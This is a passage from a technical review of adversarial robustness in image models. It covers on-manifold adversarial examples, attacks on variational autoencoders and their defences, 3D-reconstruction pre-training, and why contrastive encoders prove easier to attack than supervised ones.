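On CIFAR-10, an attacker needed a perturbation 30 times larger to fool the ordinary network if the perturbed image had to stay on the manifold. Adversarial training made the network ten times as robust to unrestricted perturbations but only 1.4 times as robust on the manifold, so most of the benefit was on images that the generator can't produce. All the classifiers were far less robust than the theoretical limits allow, which are 36% for SVHN and 10% for CIFAR-10. These figures depend on how well the generator and the attacks worked, since the real manifold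 of photographs is unknown.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided this uncertainty by using a synthetic dataset called FONTS. A known program shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then draws them as 28-by-28 images. They attacked image classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, a large amount, then searched for the rendering closest to each attacked image while keeping the letter and font fixed. The closest rendering was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

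The right angle alone is weak evidence about how attacks work, because random noise also leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle. With six transformation parameters and 784 pixels, only about 0.8% of the squared length of a random perturbation lies along the manifold. The attacks succeeded while hardly changing any of the factors that describe the transformation, which is stronger evidence.

Stutz and colleagues then changed the factors themselves, adjusting each transformation parameter by a limited amount, and looked for rendered images that the classifier got wrong. These *on-manifold adversarial examples* are normal pictures of the same letter. By definition their true class stays the same, so a classifier that recovered the factors exactly and applied the correct rule to them would have none. On-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

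Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images to see how each kind of attack relates to accuracy. With more data, the test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the networks were trained adversarially. They found similar results on handwritten characters and pictures of clothes, although there they had to approximate the manifold with trained generators. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images from the same source.

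The networks were classifiers, so the experiment doesn't directly test recovery of the factors. It is still relevant to whether recovery brings robustness, because better performance over the whole manifold did not protect the networks against perturbations that moved images off it.

Training with on-manifold adversarial examples reduced the test error, especially when training images were few. Training with ordinary adversarial examples made the task harder, and on FONTS the networks needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence that a network can be both accurate and robust, but needs more training data to be both.

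### How much of pixel space a class fills

A classifier gives an answer for every array of pixels, including arrays that don't show anything. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study what they call a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class, which is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network is confident.

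They measure the dimension of the samples by the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and equals the number of pixel values if the variance is the same in every direction. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs of a class.

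The result was similar for CLIP, a model trained contrastively to match images with captions. Inputs that it matched strongly to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528. Replacing the caption with a string of random letters gave about the same figure. Contrastive training had therefore not confined the model's concepts to anything like the set of natural images. However, CLIP learns from pairs of images and text, and there is no theorem that it recovers the factors of a scene.

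Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ among $D$ pixel values, the expected squared distance from a random point is

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10 and the radii they chose, it falls from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios. The ratio was still about 250 for the most robust ones, and only for the classes with the lowest dimension did some of the samples begin to look like horses, dogs or deer.

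The figures 3,060 and 10 are not quite comparable. A photograph of a cat with a little noise added is still recognisable as a cat, so the set of images that people would call a cat also extends in every direction, even though the set of actual cat photographs doesn't. Also, if a slight change to random noise is enough for the network to classify it as a cat, the sampling method produces images that stay close to their random starting points and keep their high dimension. A high ratio may then be partly a result of vulnerability rather than its cause. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a network can be considerably robust while the dimension is still high.

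More pixels also make attacks easier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the same images at different resolutions. On one dataset, the mean squared change needed to fool a classifier fell by a factor of 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, so the typical change per pixel fell by a factor of about four. This agrees with the example of the unused pixels, where small changes add up over more values.

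Limits like that of Fawzi and colleagues can't fully explain the trend, because they apply only to widely spread data, and the study found that realistic image classes are too tightly clustered. The study does not establish whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

### What remains of the causal hypothesis

The causal hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues relies on a mechanism remaining valid under every permitted intervention. But intervening on the factors produces new renderings, which also lie on the manifold, so remaining valid under all these interventions does not constrain the predictor off the manifold.

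A small example separates the possible routes of attack. Let $u$ describe an animal's shape and $v$ the ground's hue, which happens to match the animal's class in the training data. The image shows $u$ clearly and $v$ faintly, and 1,000 further values are always zero:

$$x = (u,\; 0.05v,\; 0, \dots, 0).$$

Suppose a classifier computes the score $x_1 + 20x_2 + 0.01\sum_{i>2} x_i$, which equals $u + v$ on all the data. A perturbation of 8/255 can move the score by up to 31 × 8/255 = 0.97. If the classifier ignores the ground's hue, the largest possible shift falls to 0.345. If it also ignores the unused values, the largest possible shift falls to 0.031.

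Ignoring the spurious factor removes most of the vulnerability here, but only because the ground's hue was faint and the shape was clear. If the shape is faint instead, the image is $(0.05u, v, 0, \dots, 0)$ and the score becomes $20x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sum_{i>2} x_i$. Ignoring the ground's hue then reduces the possible shift only from 0.97 to 0.94. Also ignoring the unused values lowers it to 0.63, and this remaining shift comes from the shape, which the classifier needs.

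The hypothesis holds up better for changes to the scene than for changes to the pixels. Moving the ground's hue from −1 to 1 shifts the original score by 2 but doesn't affect a classifier that ignores hue. Sharma (2024), in *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, favours separating factors over discarding them, so that a system can recognise objects from their class alone and still use position or hue when a decision depends on them. A separated representation would make it easy to leave out the ground's hue, but it wouldn't stop a pixel perturbation from changing the component that encodes the animal's class, because recovering the factors on the data doesn't determine how that component responds to images outside the manifold.

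## Attacks on models that disentangle factors or reconstruct the scene

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, found that variational autoencoders (VAEs) became harder to attack when a training setting was raised to put more pressure on them to disentangle their representations. However, the models that resisted attacks best were not consistently the ones that separated the factors best.

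### Two penalties

A VAE learns from single unlabelled images by compressing each one and reconstructing it. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a small Gaussian cloud of possible codes, $q(z|x)$, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each component. The decoder takes a random point from the cloud and tries to draw the original image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

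The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$. A β-VAE uses a higher value, and the extra weight is meant to encourage disentanglement.

For one component, the divergence is $(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)/2$. It is 3.8 for a cloud with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, but only 0.8 for one with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. A high $\beta$ therefore favours broad clouds near the centre. If $\beta$ is too high, all images get nearly the same cloud and the decoder can't distinguish them.

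The β-TCVAE puts the extra weight only on the *total correlation*,

$$D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the average of the clouds of all images. The total correlation is zero if the components are independent across the dataset. This penalty usually harms reconstruction less than a high $\beta$ on the whole divergence. But independent components need not be the true factors, as the rotation of two Gaussian hues showed, so neither penalty guarantees disentanglement.

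### Turning one face into another

A VAE doesn't classify images, so an attacker has no label to change. Instead, the attacker chooses a target image $x^t$ and looks for a small change $d$ that gives the original image nearly the same code as the target:

$$\min_d \; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x+d)\,\|\,q(z|x^t)\big) + \lambda \|d\|_2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the change smaller. If the attack succeeds, the decoder outputs an image like the target. In an example from Willetts and colleagues, an ordinary VAE received a slightly altered portrait of Hugh Jackman and reconstructed a face much like Anna Wintour's. An attacker can also optimize the output directly, so that the reconstruction resembles the target.

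Willetts and colleagues argue that such attacks exploit two weaknesses. A small change to the image may change the code a lot, and a small change to the code may produce a very different picture. If the encoder adds almost no noise, training does little to make neighbouring codes represent similar pictures, and the VAE can behave like a lookup table. Noise counteracts this because the decoder has to draw the right picture from any code the noise is likely to produce. If two images are likely to produce the same codes, the images need to be similar.

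They tested whether the total correlation penalty helps by attacking β-TCVAEs trained on dSprites, on rendered chairs and on faces from a 3D model. They tried 50 values of $\lambda$ for each of 20 images. On all three datasets, raising $\beta$ above 1 increased the attacker's loss, meaning the attack came less close to its goal. In many cases the loss fell again when $\beta$ became very large.

They then added the penalty to a VAE with several layers of latent variables, which they call a Seatbelt-VAE. Its decoder uses every layer, so an attacker can't succeed by manipulating only the layer closest to the image. With the strongest penalty, the attacker's loss on chairs and faces was about ten million times as high as for an ordinary VAE.

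That figure is hard to interpret. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the lowest possible loss can't exceed the divergence between the codes of the original and the target. This limit depends on how far apart a model places its codes and how much noise it adds, both of which differ between models.

Classification accuracy is easier to compare. Willetts and colleagues trained a small network to classify images from their codes, then attacked each image using a target from another class. The accuracies before the attack can be calculated from the drops in accuracy they report.

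| Images | Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | VAE | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| SVHN | β-TCVAE | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| SVHN | Seatbelt-VAE | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Seatbelt-VAE | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The penalised models lost much less accuracy. However, the attack was designed to imitate the target's code rather than to fool the classifier, and attacking the classifier directly could do more damage. The attack also penalised the size of the change without capping it, so these accuracies don't correspond to a fixed budget such as 8/255.

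Willetts and colleagues used the mutual information gap (MIG) to check whether the robust models had separated the factors. MIG is high when one component carries much more information about a factor than any other component does. Across β-TCVAEs with $\beta$ between 1 and 10 and either 8 or 32 components, they found no simple relation between MIG and the attacker's loss. They state that they do not claim disentangled representations are more robust, only that the penalties are useful. The check covers only two datasets, but it compares robustness with a measure of disentanglement rather than with the strength of a penalty.

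### What the penalty changes

If separate factors don't explain the protection, something else about the penalty must. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) develops the explanation based on noise and smoothness into a theorem. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so this is not an independent account.

A VAE's reconstructions vary at random, so the theorem needs a probabilistic definition of robustness. Camuto and colleagues take the picture that the decoder draws from the mean code of the original image. The VAE is *r-robust* to a perturbation if the reconstruction of the perturbed image is more likely than not to lie within a distance $r$ of that picture. If $R$ is the size of perturbation up to which this holds, then for small perturbations

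$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu(x)\|_F}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction lies within $r$ without an attack. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for $p = 0.5$ and about 1 for $p = 0.84$. The denominator measures how quickly the mean code changes with the pixels, much like a local Lipschitz constant. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p = 0.84$ and a denominator of 2, the guaranteed margin is about 0.25.

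The margin grows if the encoder adds more noise or becomes less steep, as long as the noise doesn't lower $p$ too much. The formula doesn't depend on whether the components match the true factors.

Camuto and colleagues also prove that, for a given decoder, the optimal encoder of a β-VAE is

$$q(z|x) \propto p(z)\, p(x|z)^{1/\beta}.$$

A one-factor example shows what this does when there is nothing to disentangle. Suppose the image is a single number $x$, which the decoder generates by adding noise with variance 0.01 to $z$. The optimal encoder then has mean $x/(1+0.01\beta)$ and variance $0.01\beta/(1+0.01\beta)$. The last column below gives the largest change in $x$ for which the VAE remains r-robust with $r = 0.5$, calculated directly rather than from the bound.

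| $\beta$ | Slope of the mean code | Standard deviation of the code | Largest tolerated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

Robustness rises with $\beta$ and then falls, because too much noise ruins the reconstruction even without an attack. The gain is small here because the decoder is fixed and already smooth. In a real VAE, the decoder trains with the encoder, so the noise can also make the decoder smoother.

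The most direct evidence comes from Camuto and colleagues, who trained VAEs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. More noise produced larger margins and better reconstructions under attack. The experiment increased the noise without raising $\beta$, so noise can protect a VAE without a stronger disentangling penalty.

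The evidence about smoothness is less direct. When Camuto and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10, the encoder became noisier and less steep, and the margins grew. They did not test steepness separately, because penalising it directly made the VAE worse at modelling images. They also did not compare the margins with a score for recovery, so their experiments can't rule out that separating the factors helped too.

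### High β under attack

An attack can fail by one study's measure and succeed by another's. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, trained β-VAEs on Fashion-MNIST with $\beta$ up to 10 and limited the length of each perturbation to 1. As $\beta$ increased, the divergence between the codes of the original and attacked images shrank, which suggests greater robustness. Yet the reconstruction of the attacked image still resembled the target more than the original.

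The noise in the codes may account for this. The average divergence between an image's code and the standard Gaussian fell from 15.1 at $\beta = 1$ to 3.9 at $\beta = 10$. When all codes are this close to the same Gaussian, the codes of two different images are also likely to be closer to each other, so a smaller movement is enough to turn one into the other. The distance an attack moves the code is therefore a poor way to compare values of $\beta$.

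Kuzina and colleagues also attacked NVAE, a much deeper hierarchical VAE that generates realistic faces. They compared images by multi-scale structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. When they attacked the top two layers, the altered portraits had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals. But the reconstructions of the altered portraits had a similarity of 0.65 to the targets' reconstructions and only 0.25 to the originals' reconstructions, so depth alone doesn't protect a VAE. This result doesn't cover the Seatbelt-VAE, which combines depth with a total correlation penalty.

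The same three researchers compared the penalties more systematically in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022). They trained models with $\beta$ of 2, 5 and 10 and reported the most robust, which gave the penalised models an advantage. The attacker tried to move the code as far as possible and could change each pixel by up to 0.1 or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change. The table shows the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and attacked images, so higher scores mean greater robustness.

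| Images | Largest change per pixel | VAE | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The penalties helped on MNIST under the larger attack but made the models slightly less robust on Fashion-MNIST. The β-VAE's scores on coloured digits are identical to its MNIST scores, including the error estimates, so its large apparent benefit on coloured digits may be a copying error.

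Attacks aimed directly at a classifier were far more damaging. Changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier on the codes from 0.90 to 0.08 for the ordinary VAE, from 0.90 to 0.11 for the β-VAE and from 0.86 to 0.05 for the β-TCVAE. Willetts and colleagues used different images and budgets, so their higher accuracies don't contradict these results. But a penalty that makes it harder to imitate a particular target evidently gives little protection against attacks that only need to cause some misclassification.

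Both studies by Kuzina and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a setting that is supposed to encourage disentanglement, so their results show the effect of the penalty, not the effect of recovering the factors.

### Attacking the code instead of the image

All these attackers change the image and can affect the code only through the encoder, but an attacker with access to the code can change it directly. Suppose a camera compresses an image with the encoder and sends the code to a receiver, which reconstructs the image with the decoder. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, studied what happens if someone alters the code on the way. The attacker looks for a small change to the code that changes the reconstructed image as much as possible or turns it into a chosen target.

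They trained β-TCVAEs on MNIST and tried to make the decoder output an all-black image. They measured reconstruction quality at increasing attack strengths and scored robustness as the area between the resulting curve and a fixed baseline. A larger area means a more robust model. The table gives their results for three measures of image quality.

| $\beta$ | Perceptual similarity (LPIPS) | Structural similarity (SSIM) | Signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) |
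|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0209 | 0.0843 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.0208 | 0.0848 | 1.009 |
| 10 | 0.0203 | 0.0833 | 0.944 |
| 30 | 0.0196 | 0.0813 | 0.883 |
| 50 | 0.0179 | 0.0744 | 0.789 |

As $\beta$ rose from 1 to 50, robustness fell by 12% to 19%, almost all of it after $\beta = 10$. On a fourth measure, FID, robustness fell until $\beta = 10$ and then partly recovered. Lu and Chen conclude that disentanglement may reduce robustness to attacks on the code. But they varied only the weight of the penalty and didn't relate the results to a measure of disentanglement.

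A stronger penalty can make attacks on the image harder but attacks on the code easier. A less steep encoder limits how far an attack on the image can move the code, but it may need a steeper decoder, which magnifies changes made directly to the code. For example, suppose an encoder shrinks all distances by a factor of four and the decoder stretches them back. Changing the image by 0.1 moves the code by 0.025 and the reconstruction by 0.1, while changing the code by 0.1 moves the reconstruction by 0.4.

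The example also shows why attacks on codes are hard to compare between models. A change of 0.1 in a code is relatively larger if the model packs all images into a small region than if it spreads them out. The total correlation penalty doesn't fix the scale of the codes, so part of the decline could come from a change of scale.

Another result fits less easily with the explanation based on noise. Lu and Chen compared VAEs with autoencoders that had the same architecture and a similar training objective but no random codes. If noise makes the decoder smoother, the VAEs should have resisted changes to the code better, but the autoencoders were slightly more robust. On MNIST, the area for structural similarity was 0.203 for the autoencoders and 0.183 for the VAEs. On CelebA, the scores were almost equal, at 0.2252 for the autoencoders and 0.2243 for the VAEs.

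### Learning three-dimensional shape first

A VAE only has to reproduce pixels, which it can do without representing an object's shape and position separately. To reconstruct a scene in three dimensions, however, a model has to infer how the object would look from other viewpoints. *Three-Dimensional Reconstruction Pre-Training as a Prior to Improve Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested whether an encoder trained this way is a better starting point for a robust classifier.

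Geon3D is a dataset of simple shapes based on Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by breaking them down into basic parts called geons. Geons differ in a few qualitative features, such as whether the main axis is straight or curved, and these features are visible from almost any angle. An arch, for example, has a curved axis, a straight-edged cross section of constant size and flat ends. The dataset contains 1,331 versions of each shape, made by stretching or shrinking it along its three axes, and each version is rendered from 50 camera positions.

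The pre-trained model was Differentiable Volumetric Rendering (DVR). Its image encoder passes a representation to a second network, which predicts the object's surface and colours. A renderer then draws the object, and training compares the result with real views. This requires no class labels, but it does require masks that separate the object from the background, which ordinary photographs don't include.

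After pre-training, the researchers discarded the renderer, attached a classifier to the encoder and trained both on attacked images of ten kinds of geon. They compared this with adversarial training alone. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, which combines four strong attacks and needs little tuning, so a model is less likely to pass it by accident than to pass a single attack.

When the researchers limited how much each pixel could change, pre-training improved robustness slightly on black backgrounds at a limit of 8/255 but reduced it at larger limits. On textured backgrounds, it helped at every limit they tried. When they instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, adversarial training alone was more robust on average with both kinds of background, and pre-training helped only slightly, on textured backgrounds under small attacks.

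The researchers also used ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models of more complex objects. There they pre-trained with pixelNeRF, which learns 3D reconstruction from images and known camera positions without needing masks. This again improved on adversarial training alone, and it did better than pre-training on two-dimensional images with methods that included an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE. The comparison suggests that the benefit doesn't come simply from seeing more images or learning to reconstruct pixels.

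These experiments suggest that learning about geometry helps modestly. Pre-training helped adversarial training in some conditions, but the results don't show that it would protect a classifier without adversarial training. The classification results come from single training runs, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. The experiments also don't show how well the encoder recovered shape and camera position, or how much of this information remained after adversarial training changed its weights.

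### Keeping the decoder

The Geon3D classifiers discard the renderer after pre-training, but a model can also keep its decoder and use it to check the encoder's output. An attacked image still looks almost like the original, so if the attack makes the encoder produce the code of a different image, the decoder's reconstruction won't match the input, which shows that the code is wrong.

Kuzina and colleagues propose a defence that uses this mismatch to correct the code. It starts from the encoder's code and takes partly random steps towards codes that are likely under the prior and that decode to images matching the input. The steps follow Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution. The defence doesn't change how the VAE trains and doesn't need a disentangling penalty.

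It improved reconstruction on all three datasets. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, it raised the similarity between the two reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.76 on MNIST, from 0.47 to 0.54 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.19 to 0.90 on coloured digits. These gains are larger and more consistent than those from the penalties.

Classification improved less. Under changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the defence raised accuracy on MNIST from 0.08 to 0.25. On unaltered images, it lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.76 on MNIST and from 1.00 to 0.42 for the digits in coloured MNIST. Kuzina and colleagues say that the defence doesn't harm performance on unaltered images, which is true of reconstruction but not of these classifiers.

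In Kuzina and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker did not know about the defence. When they gave the attacker access to it, successful attacks were much harder to construct. But they used only one basic kind of attack, and acknowledge that researchers have developed more sophisticated ones against other defences. A method that takes many random steps is also hard to attack by following gradients, even if damaging perturbations exist. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness here than for an ordinary network.

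### Classifying by reconstruction

*Analysis by synthesis* uses the decoder itself to classify images. Lukas Schott and colleagues applied it to MNIST in 2018, training a separate VAE for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, their method searches each VAE for the code that best explains the image, then chooses the digit whose VAE explains it best. This resembles the search that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, but uses learned decoders and accepts approximate matches. Schölkopf and colleagues cite this kind of defence in support of the causal hypothesis.

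A simplified version of the method shows where the robustness comes from. Suppose it chooses the digit whose VAE can generate the picture nearest to the input image. If the nearest 3 is at a distance of 2 and the nearest picture of any other digit is at a distance of 8, an attacker who changes the input by a length $s$ can increase the first distance to at most $2+s$ and reduce the second to no less than $8-s$, so the answer can't change if $s$ is less than 3.

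This guarantee depends on how one measures the perturbation. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so if every pixel may change by 0.3, the perturbation's length can reach $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$, well beyond the safe limit of 3. The guarantee also requires the search to find the nearest picture. A search that stops too early may miss the correct digit, and an attacker can try to cause this.

The guarantee doesn't depend on disentanglement. If we rotated or twisted each VAE's codes and adjusted its decoder to match, the VAE would generate the same set of images, so all distances and the classifier's classifications would stay the same. The robustness comes from modeling which images each digit can produce (the mechanism $f$ in the causal hypothesis), not from recovering the true factors $z$.

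Digits are a favourable case, since a small VAE can model their shapes well. For more varied images, researchers have turned to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can use a caption as a guide. A *diffusion classifier* adds noise to an image and picks whichever of several captions helps the model remove it most accurately. *Three-Dimensional Reconstruction Pre-Training as a Prior to Improve Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* cites evidence that classifiers built from text-to-image diffusion models match people in their preference for shape over texture. This preference may help with images whose texture is misleading, such as a cat with elephant skin, but it is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations, which an attacker chooses after studying the particular classifier. A diffusion classifier also gives no direct estimate of an object's position or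 lighting, so even strong resistance to attack wouldn't show that it had recovered the factors of the scene.

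## Adversarial robustness of models trained on photographs

Most encoders in practical use have no decoder to check their output, and they were trained on photographs, whose true factors nobody knows. Researchers can't directly measure how well these encoders recover those factors, so they compare how easily encoders trained by different methods can be attacked. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) found that contrastive encoders were usually easier to attack than encoders trained on labels.

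### Contrastive and supervised encoders

Gupta and colleagues' most controlled comparison trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, with almost the same augmentations. Some networks learned from labels with the usual classification loss, and others with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together all images of the same class. The self-supervised networks used ordinary contrastive learning, which pulls together only views of the same image. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255.

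| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, classification loss | 95.4 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
| Labels, contrastive loss | 95.5 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 |
| No labels, contrastive loss | 92.7 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 8.7 |

The self-supervised networks came last on both datasets. But the attack budget was an eighth of the usual 8/255, and at 8/255 both the self-supervised and the ordinary supervised network scored 0% on CIFAR-10. The comparison therefore shows only which network fails first as the attack grows.

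Gupta and colleagues also attacked widely used encoders trained on ImageNet. In the next table, PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard step-by-step attack, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches.

| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.7 | 28.2 | 0.7 | 16.2 |
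| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.6 | 32.6 | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 81.1 | 59.6 | 27.5 | 47.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 78.0 | 58.0 | 14.1 | 51.5 |

Adversarial perturbations of at most 0.25/255 removed most of SimCLR's accuracy, though this is only a quarter of one colour step, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo v3, did much worse than supervised training on the same architecture, while BYOL, which uses no negatives, did slightly better.

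DINO doesn't use negatives either, but its results are mixed. It beat the supervised transformer under AutoAttack at the smallest budget, but kept only about half as much accuracy as the transformer under PGD at 1/255. Different teams had trained these networks in different ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the loss.

Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain why self-supervised models are less robust to adversarial attacks. On UCF101, a set of video clips of human actions, the contrastive method TCLR reached 75.5% accuracy on clean clips, compared with 59.4% for a supervised network. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TCLR fell to 4.0% and the supervised network to 12.6%.

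All the ImageNet encoders in this comparison use methods from 2020 and 2021. Newer self-supervised encoders differ in their losses, training data and size, so we can't infer their robustness from this table.

### Even spread and narrow margins

Gupta and colleagues attribute the adversarial vulnerability of contrastive models to *false negatives*, images of the same class as the anchor that training pushes away from it along with the rest of the batch. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the other images in a batch are false negatives. The images' representations end up spread evenly over the sphere, so each class covers a wide region and many images lie close to the boundary with another class. A supervised contrastive loss can pack each class into a small region, with wide gaps between classes.

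The measured distances fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class for the supervised contrastive network, and 1.19 times for the self-supervised one. The accompanying geometric argument is weaker because it assumes that the distance from the centre of a class to its boundary is proportional to the area the class covers. In high dimensions, this distance depends only weakly on area. On a sphere in 128 dimensions, a region with a tenth of the area is only about 2% narrower.

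A better test is to remove the false negatives and see whether robustness improves. Gupta and colleagues did this without labels by excluding negatives whose representations were very similar to the anchor's. The similarity threshold started at 0.99 and fell to 0.7 as the representations became more reliable. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about half way to the supervised contrastive network's 24.3%. False negatives therefore seem to contribute to the robustness gap between the two kinds of network.

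A representation can have wide margins without being robust to pixel changes. Suppose an encoder outputs one number between 0 and 1, and the class changes at 0.5. An image at 0.45 has a margin of 0.05. Now add a final step that sends everything below 0.49 to 0 and everything above 0.51 to 1, with a steep slope in between. The image's margin grows to 0.5, but an attacker needs the same pixel change as before to move it across the boundary, because the encoder has become steeper in proportion. Gupta and colleagues measured distances between classes but not how far an attack moves each representation, so we can't tell from the ratios of 1.98 and 1.19 how much of the difference in robustness comes from the margins.

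If they are right, their explanation counts against the hope that recovery brings robustness, because several recovery theorems require an even spread. The optimal encoder in the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues covers the sphere uniformly, and LeJEPA trains its representations towards a Gaussian, which in many dimensions is close to a uniform distribution on a sphere. An encoder that keeps position, lighting and colour has to spread the images of one class along all of these factors, while a supervised network can discard them. Under this explanation, LeJEPA should share some of SimCLR's weakness, and attacking both models could test this.

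### Training on attacked images without labels

Adversarial training has a far larger effect than removing false negatives, and it doesn't need labels. RoCL and ACL, two methods from 2020, include attacked images in contrastive training. RoCL's attack targets an image's individual identity instead of its class, so the encoder learns to recognise the same image after it has been perturbed.

On CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues measured 40.8% accuracy for RoCL and 39.8% for ACL under AutoAttack at 8/255, where the same kind of network without adversarial training scores 0%. Removing false negatives raised accuracy under attack to 43.1% and 41.3%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.7% to about 86% for both methods, and removing false negatives brought it back up to 87.9%.

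Adversarial training adds training images that lie off the data manifold in the directions an attacker would choose, which the recovery theorems do not cover. These results give no evidence that RoCL or ACL recovers the factors of a scene better than SimCLR does.

### Defences based on causal graphs

Some defences start from the causal hypothesis instead. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) models a photograph as the joint effect of content and style, where only content determines the label. Content and style are independent in this model, but they become dependent once the image is known. For example, a brownish patch may show a brown animal in white light or a white animal in brownish light, so once a viewer has seen the patch, learning the colour of the light tells them something about the animal. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks learn such associations between style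 and label, and that attackers exploit them.

Their method splits the representation into a content part and a style part that is orthogonal to it. Write $\ell_C$ for the classification loss when the network predicts the label from the content part, and $\ell_S$ for the loss when it predicts from the style part with noise added. With an attack $\delta$, training minimises

$$\ell_C(x+\delta) + \gamma\,\ell_C(x) + \lambda\left[\ell_S(x+\delta) + \beta\,\ell_S(x)\right].$$

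The style terms don't remove style. They encourage the relation between style and label to stay the same when someone attacks the image.

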